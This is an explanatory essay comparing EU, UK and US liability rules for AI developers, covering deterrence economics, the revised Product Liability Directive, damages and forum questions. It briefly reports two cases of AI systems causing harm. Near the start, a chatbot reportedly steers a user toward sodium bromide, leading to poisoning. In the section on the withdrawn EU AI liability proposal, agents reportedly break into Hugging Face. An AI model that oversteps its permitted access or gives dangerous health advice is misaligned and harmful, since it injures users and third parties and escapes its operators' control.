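# Do differing national liability rules make AI developers safer or riskier?

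## How liability is meant to make firms careful

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Countries have different rules on when that duty arises and how much the payer owes, so a company that sells an AI system abroad may owe a great deal for an injury in one country and little or nothing for the same injury in another. Whether these differences make AI developers safer or riskier depends on how a firm responds to selling under several sets of rules.

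*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for his health. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it for three months with sodium bromide he had bought online. He then came to an emergency department worried that his neighbor was poisoning him, and within a day of admission he was hallucinating. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered.

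Now suppose that one developer sells the same chatbot in Paris, Chicago and London, and that a user in each city follows the same advice and suffers the same harm. The three users would have to prove different things and could collect different amounts, because French law follows an EU directive on defective products, Illinois has its own state law, and London comes under a British statute of 1987 as well as the law of negligence. A jurisdiction's rules on who must pay for harm, when, and how much are called its liability regime.

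### The basic legal terms

Tort law determines when the victim of an accident can recover losses from whoever caused it. For example, a driver who hits a parked car owes the owner for the repair, even though the two have no contract.

Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it took less care than the law required. The patient in Chicago might have to show that the developer skipped a test for dangerous dietary advice that a reasonable developer would have run. Strict liability removes the need to prove a lack of care. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a neighbor whose dog slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbor has to pay for the damage even if the fence was good.

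Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products, such as a water heater that bursts and ruins the floor. It is strict in the sense that the buyer need not show that the maker was careless. But the buyer still has to show a defect, and proving a defect in design can be a lot like proving carelessness. An influential 1998 guide for American judges moved design defects to a test that weighs risk against usefulness, which is closer to negligence, according to a correction in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. A chatbot's bad advice will usually be a design problem. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a manufacturing defect is a flaw in one particular item, while the flaws of an AI model run through the whole product line. Strict liability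 may therefore help an injured user less than its name suggests.

Under any of these rules, the patient must also show that the chatbot caused the injury. The doctors in the bromide case never saw the man's chat log. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the reply included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. That reply is suggestive evidence, but a court may require more.

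### Deterrence

Tort law compensates victims, but it also gives firms a reason to prevent injuries. This second effect, called deterrence, works through expected liability, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the amount the firm would actually have to pay. The firm weighs expected liability against the cost of care, which is what it spends on testing, safeguards, monitoring and other ways to make harm less likely.

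In general, a firm keeps spending on care until the next precaution would cost more than the expected liability it saves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer sells in one country only, expects ten bromide-type injuries a year, and would have to pay $200,000 for each, an expected liability of $2 million a year. A filter that catches dangerous questions about diet costs $300,000 and prevents five of the injuries. That saves $1 million, so the firm buys the filter. Having doctors review the chatbot's health answers would cost another $500,000 and prevent two more injuries, which saves only $400,000, so the firm doesn't pay for the reviews.

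In the simplest version of the theory, strict liability and negligence lead firms to take the same level of care, provided that victims sue, courts set the standard of care correctly, and the firm can pay. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell sets out this result, which goes back to work from 1973, in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). In the example, a strictly liable developer buys the filter and then pays $1 million for the five injuries that still happen. Under negligence, if the courts regard the filter as reasonable care, the developer buys the same filter and pays nothing for the injuries. Strict liability does reduce sales, because the price of the chatbot has to cover that $1 million, and so fewer people are exposed to the risk.

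Two countries' liability regimes can look quite different on paper and still give a developer the same reason to be careful. How much care firms take depends on how much they expect to pay. If victims collect $300,000 each instead of $200,000, the doctors' review saves $600,000 and becomes worth buying. If only a quarter of victims ever sue for the original $200,000, even the filter saves just $250,000, and a strictly liable firm leaves it out. Under negligence, care also depends heavily on what judges expect. If they treat the doctors' review as part of reasonable care, the firm will pay $800,000 for both measures, because using only the filter and losing five lawsuits would cost $1.3 million. Shavell notes that firms tend to take more care than the standard requires, to be safe, when they can't tell how a court will judge their precautions.

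Scholars disagree about how well negligence law applies to AI. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that current US law falls short, partly because it requires provable negligence. In later work that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that a model may do harm in ways that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court could not name a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law, because releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be negligent, much as it is negligent to market a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was unpredictable, and found none. If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence and strict liability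 differ less for AI than Weil supposes.

A firm can reduce its expected liability by making harm less likely or by making harm harder to prove. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer's own safety tests may give the other side's lawyers evidence that it knew about a risk, which can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. The way a developer releases a model also affects what victims can prove. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can keep logs of what users did. If it lets anyone download the model, victims will often struggle to show that this model was involved, so the riskier form of release may lead to fewer payouts. Heavier liability could therefore lead at least some firms to test less and be less open about risks.

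### How regulation differs

Liability can make developers pay for harm after it happens, while regulation sets minimum standards they must meet beforehand. A regulator might require every chatbot that answers health questions to pass a test before anyone can sell it. A developer that skips the test breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. Under liability alone, the developer could sell the untested chatbot and risk having to pay damages if it harmed someone.

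Negligence is a little like regulation, since a court compares the firm's conduct with a standard. But in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell observes that authorities ordinarily assess compliance with a regulation whether or not harm occurs, whereas courts assess negligence only after harm has occurred. This makes negligence cheaper to enforce and allows courts to examine each case in more detail.

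*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers of advanced AI know far more about their models than officials do, which favors liability, but the worst accidents could cost more than any developer owns, which favors regulation. Ramakrishnan calls for rules that apply before harm occurs, in addition to tort law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, prefers to rely on general tort law and the courts, arguing that regulators of a fast-moving technology have to write rules before the questions are settled.

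Shavell's model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) implies that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes giving developers protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse in exchange for earning a safety certificate from a government-authorized private body.

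Regulation and liability give firms that sell abroad different choices. A developer that wants to obey a foreign regulation must either meet the minimum or stay out of the market. Under a foreign liability rule, it can also sell the product unchanged, pay when it loses a case, and add the cost to the price. Most of the evidence that one country's strict rules raise standards in others comes from regulation, where firms don't have that last option, so it may not apply to liability.

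### What a developer can do about differing regimes

Suppose the developer in the three-city example expects to pay far more for an injury in Paris than for one in Chicago or London.

A firm could build one chatbot that is safe enough for French law and sell it everywhere. Users in Chicago would then get a safety filter that American lawsuits alone would not have made worth buying. Or the firm could sell separate versions, with the filter on only for French users. This is fairly easy with software, though the firm might have trouble explaining to a Chicago jury why it switched off a safeguard it already owned.

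It could also withhold the product from France, or only the risky part, by having the chatbot refuse all questions about diet there. Ramakrishnan worries about this response in particular. Much of the benefit of a powerful model goes to people who never pay the developer, and a developer that must pay for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may keep useful abilities off the market. Unpredictable courts make this problem worse. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that court errors make the outcome of lawsuits uncertain, which discourages firms from entering a market or trying something new.

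Finally, the developer could leave the chatbot as it is and arrange not to pay, for example through contracts. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* recounts that when a reporter asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A court may or may not accept such terms as a defense. Firms can also practice regulatory arbitrage, arranging where or how they do business so that a more lenient law applies.

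A firm may also have too little money to pay for the harm it causes, in which case lawyers call it judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, since the providers are often young companies with limited funds and frequently limit their liability by contract. Large firms can be judgment-proof too. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways, one with a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage and the other with a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, the firm has no financial reason to prefer the first, because either accident would cost it everything it has.

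### Telling the responses apart

The responses leave different traces, if one can observe the product in both a strict market and a lenient one.

| Response | Product in Paris | Product in Chicago | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single version | Safer | Safer | Fewer injuries in both cities |
| Separate versions | Safer | As before | Fewer injuries in Paris only |
| Withholding | Gone, or missing a feature | As before | French users lose the benefits along with the risks |
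| Avoiding payment | As before | As before | New contracts, insurance or company structure; victims collect less |

The most useful evidence would come from a country that changed its liability rules and nothing else. Researchers could then compare the product before and after the change, both in that country and in places where the law stayed the same. Payouts alone are not enough evidence, because they fall both when a firm prevents injuries and when it gets better at avoiding payment for them.

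It is harder to tell why a firm takes care. Responding to the bromide case in 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson also said that the company was working to reduce the risks of its services and training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. These steps may well have helped users in every country, but fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason for them. Another is fear of bad publicity. Ramakrishnan cites several empirical studies in which the damage litigation did to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money did. A lawsuit in Paris can be reported in Chicago, so a firm might improve its chatbot everywhere even if the French damages were trivial.

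Withholding or delaying a product is evidence about liability only if the decision followed from what the firm expected to pay injured people. Anthropic gave certain parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, access to one powerful model before releasing it more broadly. Ramakrishnan describes such staged release as a way to reduce misuse, for instance by letting defenders patch weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. That reason would apply even if liability rules were the same in every country. It is also easy to mistake a late launch in Europe for a response to European liability when it has another legal cause. If a developer keeps its chatbot out of France while it settles with a privacy regulator how it may use personal data, or because competition law would force it to open the product to rivals, the right of injured people in France to sue played no part in the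 decision.

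## What AI developers owe under EU, US and UK law

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive or PLD, treats software as a product and makes its maker strictly liable for its defects. It replaces a 1985 directive, and lawyers long disagreed about whether that one covered software. Britain still uses the statute it passed to carry out the 1985 directive, and in the United States, whether software counts as a product depends mostly on state courts. The EU's rules are broadly stricter than those in the US, but developers would probably pay more in the US, at least for the worst injuries.

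### The revised EU directive

The PLD applies to software that runs on a user's device or in the cloud, including free services that a business provides. Under the directive's preamble, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The main exemption is for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the company, not the original author, is liable for the model's defects.

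Many AI products come from two firms, such as a diet app that a deployer builds on a developer's model. If a defect in the model makes the app dangerous, an injured user can claim full compensation from either firm, and the two then settle who bears the cost. A deployer that substantially changes the model outside the developer's control, and then markets the result, becomes a manufacturer itself. When the developer is outside the EU, the user may also be able to sue an importer or representative.

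It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice. Its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader who had followed an Austrian newspaper's tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, which should have read minutes. The court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer about sodium bromide is also information. The patient would reply that the answer came from software behaving dangerously, and that the directive expressly covers AI systems. The patient's argument seems stronger to the extent that the program composed the answer itself, but a court will have to settle the point.

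Under the PLD, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use, including some kinds of misuse, and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. An otherwise defective product remains defective even if it comes with a warning, such as a line in the terms of service telling users not to rely on a chatbot for medical advice. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable when that behavior causes harm. These rules partly address Weil's concern about negligence, because the victim doesn't have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

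A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The preamble states this rule for products such as life-sustaining medical devices. If courts extended it to AI, one successful claim could make later ones much easier, because many users share the same model.

Under the directive, people but not companies can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. The directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*. It also removes national ceilings on total liability, such as Germany's €85 million limit for injuries from a single defect.

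The PLD still does not cover purely financial loss, or discrimination and breaches of privacy that cause no other damage. The exclusion of financial loss matters more as AI systems start to handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts an AI agent that injures someone with one that loses a client's money. The PLD makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for the injury, but gives the client no claim for the lost money. The client would have to rely on the contract or on national law.

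### How a victim proves the case

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For AI, that could be nearly impossible without the developer's records, such as the chat log that was missing in the bromide case.

Under the PLD, the patient in Paris first gives the court enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, which might include the chat log and safety test results, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. It must do the same if the patient shows that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically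 cause damage of that kind.

In technically complex cases, the patient may have the developer's evidence and still face "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link. It is then enough to show that the defect or link is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of such difficulty and says a claimant should not have to explain how the AI system works to prove that the difficulty exists. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

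These rules change the value of keeping records. A developer with no logs has little to disclose in court, but if EU or national law required the product to keep logs, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where no such duty exists, developers still have an incentive to keep quiet about risks, though a weaker one than before.

### The defenses

The most important defense for AI developers is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't plead that its own staff missed a published result. The relevant period extends for as long as the product stays under the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still update its chatbot therefore has to keep up with the research, because it may lose the defense once a previously undiscoverable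 flaw becomes discoverable.

It is hard to predict how this defense will work for AI. A developer might argue that no test could have revealed that its model would recommend bromide in a particular conversation. The patient could reply that everyone knew language models sometimes give dangerous medical advice. The outcome depends on whether a court defines the defect as the specific answer or the general tendency, and the directive doesn't settle this.

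Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after they released the product. The PLD removes this defense for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A developer owes the victim no less because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm, although it may owe less if the victim was at fault. Contract terms can't limit its liability to the injured person. Victims must sue within three years of learning the relevant facts, and their right to compensation generally ends after ten years.

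### Late and uneven national laws

The PLD covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had the wrong day, which the EU corrected in May 2026. Products already on sale stay under the old rules, but this will protect AI developers less than makers of products that don't change after sale. An AI system that is substantially modified by an update or continued learning counts as newly released on the date of the change. Developers also replace their models often, so most popular chatbots could come under the new rules fairly soon.

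Each of the 27 member states must write the directive into its own law, and many are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August 2026. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken only early steps and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, bringing the total to at least four. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

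France was among the seven with no published draft. This affects the Paris patient because a directive binds governments, and a private person generally can't rely on it directly against a company. If France misses the deadline, French judges will have to interpret existing law in line with the PLD as far as its wording allows. The patient might also be able to claim compensation from the French state for the delay. EU law will therefore differ in strictness between Paris and Berlin for a while.

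Some differences will remain after every state has implemented the PLD. In principle, national laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive, but it lets states drop the defense that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland does so, so a developer there could have to pay for a defect that nobody could have found. Hungary limits the defense for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. States also decide how much to award for pain and suffering.

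Other differences may be unlawful. In their drafts, Sweden and Finland dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, according to *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Victims there might qualify for a presumption more easily, unless the Court of Justice decides that the change breaks the directive's ban on stricter national rules. Disclosure rules also vary. Denmark's draft would let courts make a defendant compile new documents, while Finland's covers only existing material and rules out fines for refusing, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. A Finnish developer that refuses might still lose the case, because the court can presume that the product was defective.

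### The AI liability law that the EU dropped

In 2022, alongside the PLD, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. It could have helped people the PLD leaves out, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

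In October 2026 the withdrawal split the parties in the European Parliament that support the Commission's president. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in which the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covered AI testing and development. The center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

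Kokalari's reply doesn't quite meet the objection, because the AI Act is regulation and doesn't give an injured person a right to damages. A better argument against a new law is that the PLD already covers the gravest harms and no court has yet had a chance to apply it. That argument is weaker for accidents during testing, which *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) identifies as part of the renewed debate. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The PLD wouldn't help a victim like Hugging Face, because it compensates only natural persons. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

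### The United Kingdom

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 (CPA) put the EU's 1985 directive into British law and remains in force after Brexit. Part 1 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, and defines a product as goods or electricity. Its test for a defect is close to the PLD's. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally have a right to expect.

A car with faulty braking software is clearly a defective product under the CPA, but a chatbot that a user reaches through a website may not be a product. In a 1996 case about a local tax program, a Court of Appeal judge suggested that a disk carrying a program counts as goods but the program alone does not. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in an English dispute that selling downloaded software was a sale of goods. But that case concerned the rights of sales agents, and a British court could decline to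 apply it to the CPA.

If the CPA doesn't apply, the London patient has to prove negligence. A legal statement on liability for AI harms from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person. The patient would therefore have to show that a person or company, such as the developer, owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. The statement is not binding, but English courts have relied on the group's earlier work on digital assets. Even if the CPA applies, the patient gets none of the PLD's presumptions about defects and causation.

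The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published proposals on product liability on 8 October 2026 and is taking comments until 14 January 2027. Any change would need further steps after that, so the current wording of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (CPA) will apply to developers for some time. The autumn Budget also included a pledge on liability for cyber breaches. The CPA doesn't cover many of the losses from such breaches, because they are purely financial or fall on businesses.

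Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland must implement the PLD by the same deadline as EU member states under post-Brexit arrangements, according to *Transposition Time* by the law firm CMS. Faegre Drinker found no significant progress there by June 2026. Once the rules are in place, a user in Belfast will be able to bring a strict liability claim over a chatbot that a user in Liverpool may not be able to bring. This would be a useful test of how developers respond, because the two cities share a currency, a language and much of their law. However, Northern Ireland has only about two million people, so a developer might reasonably ignore the difference.

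### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on who pays when an AI system injures someone. State law decides, and an injured person can usually sue for both negligence and product liability. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the 1998 guide that moved design defects closer to negligence, defines a product as tangible personal property. It includes other things only when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Judges applying this definition have disagreed about whether software is a product.

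Some American courts distinguish between a product and the ideas it contains. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court held that the contents of a book are not a product, although it suggested that software might be. In 2020 another federal appeals court decided that an algorithm for assessing criminal defendants was not a product under New Jersey law. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. In litigation over social media, a judge in California has taken a middle course by looking at each feature separately.

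The Chicago patient would therefore face much the same objection as the Paris patient, that bad advice is information rather than a product. In Illinois, a plaintiff can prove a defective design by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its risks outweighed its benefits. The consumer test resembles the PLD's. If the court finds that the chatbot isn't a product, the patient can still argue that the developer was careless. The legal labels matter less than they seem to, although the American patient has no equivalent of the PLD's presumption for complex cases.

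States also disagree about how to divide damages among those at fault. Colorado adopted a rule in 2026 on dividing fault over AI systems, and its general law already makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Under the PLD, the victim can collect all the damages from one liable firm. The difference can be very large for a developer whose deployer is careless or insolvent. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida, another state that divides damages by fault, put the losses from a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot at $129 million. It held the driver two-thirds responsible, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that sum. Under the PLD, the driver's carelessness would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims.

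Congress has considered both expanding liability and limiting state law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. At the end of September 2026, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill that would impose strict liability.

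Other politicians want federal law to override state rules on AI, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't abolish the ordinary law of negligence. Pre-emption could make the US much more lenient if Congress extended it to lawsuits for injury. If it covered only state safety regulation, injured people could still sue developers before the same juries.

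### What a developer should expect to pay

The United States and Europe differ in how many victims make claims, how often they win and how much they collect, but the legal definition of a product explains little of this difference.

An American lawyer will often take an injury case for a share of the winnings, typically about a third, so a client who loses pays no fee. The losing client also doesn't normally have to pay the developer's legal costs. Before trial, the lawyer can demand internal documents and question the developer's engineers under oath. A jury then decides the award, and it may add punitive damages if the company's conduct was bad enough. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but they can still be several times as large. In the Autopilot case, Tesla owed $200 million in punitive damages in addition to $43 million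 in compensation.

Since the late 1990s, American courts have rarely allowed injured people to sue together in a class action, because their injuries and circumstances differ too much. Instead, they gather thousands of separate suits before a single judge, which lets lawyers share the cost of evidence and puts heavy pressure on companies to settle.

In Europe, professional judges set damages, usually guided by published scales. French law forbids lawyers to work purely for a share of the winnings and does not allow punitive damages. English courts award punitive damages only in a few narrow situations. Public health systems also pay for most treatment, which removes one of the main reasons to sue.

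Europeans made little use of the 1985 directive. In a 2018 report, the European Commission counted at least 798 claims across the EU between 2000 and 2016, or about 47 a year. The true number must be higher, because many claims never appear in public databases. Even so, American federal courts alone often receive tens of thousands of product liability suits a year, mostly in a few mass disputes over drugs and medical devices.

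The PLD should raise the European figure. Inside Privacy expects more claims, partly because states must publish final appeal judgments, which could alert other victims. In *Product liability extended*, the German chamber of commerce (DIHK) also expects people to be more willing to sue. Both have some reason to stress the danger, since Inside Privacy is the blog of a firm that advises companies on it and DIHK represents those companies. Nicolas (2026) is more cautious in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expecting the practical effect to become clear only with the first judgments.

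### One injury in three cities

Suppose that the bromide patient's injury, three weeks in hospital followed by full recovery, happens in each city, and that each patient wins.

Judges in Paris often consult a guide by Benoît Mornet, himself a judge, which rates suffering on a scale of one to seven. Grades three and four, which seem about right here, correspond to €4,000 to €20,000. Three weeks of complete incapacity adds roughly €600. The patient would also recover lost earnings, and the public health insurer could reclaim the cost of treatment.

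In London, the Judicial College's 2024 guidelines suggest about £5,000 to £12,000 for a poisoning that puts someone in hospital for some days and clears up within a year or two. A court that focused on the hallucinations might instead use the bracket for moderate psychiatric harm, which goes up to about £23,000. The developer would also owe lost earnings and hospital charges.

Chicago has no such scale. US hospitals spend roughly $3,000 on each day of inpatient care, according to the health research group KFF, so the treatment alone might come to $63,000. The jury would choose a sum for pain and suffering, which Illinois does not generally cap. The best available data on jury decisions are old. In *Tort Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that plaintiffs won only about a fifth of product liability trials that did not involve asbestos. The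 median award to those who won was around $500,000.

| | Paris | London | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely legal basis | PLD, or older French law if France is late | Negligence, or the CPA if a chatbot counts as goods | Illinois negligence and product liability |
| Who sets the award | Judge | Judge | Jury |
| Award for suffering | About €4,500 to €21,000 | About £5,000 to £23,000 | No scale or general cap |
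| Punitive damages | No | Very rarely | Possible |
| Help with proof | Disclosure; presumptions under the PLD | Disclosure | Broad disclosure and questioning under oath |

A winning patient would collect far more in Chicago, but might never find a lawyer. Suppose the case is worth $250,000 and has a one-in-five chance of success. A lawyer on a one-third contingency fee can expect about $17,000 from it, and expert witnesses on the design of language models could easily cost more than that. If the patient had died and the case were worth $5 million, the lawyer could expect about $333,000. American lawyers therefore tend to turn down cases involving moderate injuries and take those involving severe ones.

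As a result, the EU can be stricter than the US for ordinary injuries. Suppose 100 patients are injured in Paris and 100 in Chicago, with invented rates of claiming. If 20 patients in Paris claim and win €20,000 each, the developer pays €400,000. If two in Chicago sue, each with a one-in-five chance of winning $500,000, the developer should expect to pay $200,000 plus its own legal fees. But if Parisians claim as rarely as Europeans did under the old directive, and only two come forward, the developer pays just €40,000 in Paris. Where it pays more depends on how many Europeans use their new rights, which nobody knows yet.

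For deaths, the order depends much less on such guesses. Mornet's guide suggests €20,000 to €30,000 for a spouse's grief, and English law fixed the bereavement award at £15,120 in 2020. Lost income can add substantially to both. An Illinois jury can award millions for grief alone, and may add punitive damages. Such awards are not typical. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' study of punitive damages in 2005, only about 5% of winning plaintiffs in civil trials received any, and the median was $64,000. But a large developer has to plan for the exceptions, because a single one can cost more than hundreds of European claims combined.

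So a developer that cared only about damages might spend more on preventing deaths because of what it could owe in Chicago, and more on preventing moderate injuries because of what it could owe in Paris. The damages it could owe in London give it the least reason to do either, as long as it is unclear whether the CPA covers software.

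## Whose law applies when AI harm crosses a border

A developer that moves its head office to Singapore and its servers to Iceland will usually have the same liability to an injured user in Paris as before. Courts choose the applicable law mainly based on where the victim lives, where the product is sold and where the injury happens, none of which changes when the developer moves. The developer's location matters more for which court may hear the case and whether a victim who wins can collect the money.

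### Which court may hear the case

The patient in Paris can sue at home. Under EU rules, consumers can sue over a contract in their own courts if the business directs its activities to their country, even if it has no office in the EU. French courts can also hear claims for harm suffered in France. British consumers have a similar right to sue at home over a contract, and English courts can hear a claim for an injury suffered in England, though they may decline if another country's courts are clearly more suitable.

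In the United States, a company can be sued on almost any claim in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. In other states, the claim must relate to the company's business there. The Supreme Court read this requirement broadly in *Ford v. Montana* (2021), which concerned one accident in Montana and another in Minnesota. Ford had first sold both cars in other states and argued that people could sue it only where it had designed, built or sold the particular car. The Court disagreed because Ford sold identical cars in Montana and Minnesota, as Wasserman explains in *Selling cars in a forum state “relates to” a claim*. According to the opinion, quoted in Crowell's *The Supreme Court Rejects "Causation-Only" Test for Specific Jurisdiction* (2021), it is enough that a company "serves a market for a product in a State" and the product injures a resident there.

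By this reasoning, the Chicago patient can sue in Illinois if the developer markets its chatbot there, wherever it keeps its servers. The Court left open how the rule applies to internet transactions, but a federal appeals court took a similar approach in 2025. It let a Californian sue the Canadian company Shopify in California over tracking software on his phone, although Shopify had not singled out California.

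Foreign developers can avoid lawsuits in American courts a little more easily. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that a New Jersey worker who lost four fingers in a metal-cutting machine couldn't sue its British maker in New Jersey, because the maker had sold through an American distributor and had not targeted that state. An AI developer that reaches Americans only through an independent distributor might make the same argument.

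### When an American court sends the case abroad

Foreign victims often prefer to sue in the US, where damages are higher. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had shut down Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account the previous June after conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) counts 41 suits in California over the shooting. *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) reports that the province is one of the plaintiffs.

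OpenAI is based in California, so a court there can hear these cases. But American judges can dismiss a case that another country's courts are better placed to decide, a doctrine called forum non conveniens. OpenAI asked for this in September. It argues that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's policing, mental-health care, gun laws and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The individual plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California. They add that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful-death law. Where the cases would be heard still seemed undecided in early December.

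In another Canadian case, news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario for copyright infringement, and OpenAI argued that the case belonged in the US. Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). OpenAI's positions in the two cases are compatible, since the disputes concern different conduct in different places, but they are also what one would expect from a company that looks for the more favorable court each time.

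A 1981 Supreme Court decision, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*, is an obstacle to the families' complaint about British Columbia's law. A small plane had crashed in the Scottish Highlands, killing the pilot and five passengers, all Scottish. The plaintiff sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the US, and openly admitted doing so because American law was more generous. The Court held that a less favorable foreign law "should not, by itself, bar dismissal", according to the opinion published by FindLaw. It made an exception for a foreign remedy so inadequate that it amounts to no remedy at all. A family that could recover only funeral costs might have a case for the exception, but merely receiving less than in California would not be enough.

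The Court also thought that trying such cases in America would give manufacturers little extra reason to be careful. That may be wrong for a product with most of its users abroad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot injures ten people a year, two in the US and eight elsewhere. Each victim would collect $200,000 in an American court or $10,000 in a foreign one. A filter costs $300,000 and prevents half of the injuries in each group. If American courts hear every case, the filter saves the developer $1 million in damages. If the foreign victims have to sue at home, it saves only $240,000, so the developer leaves it out, and American users go without it too.

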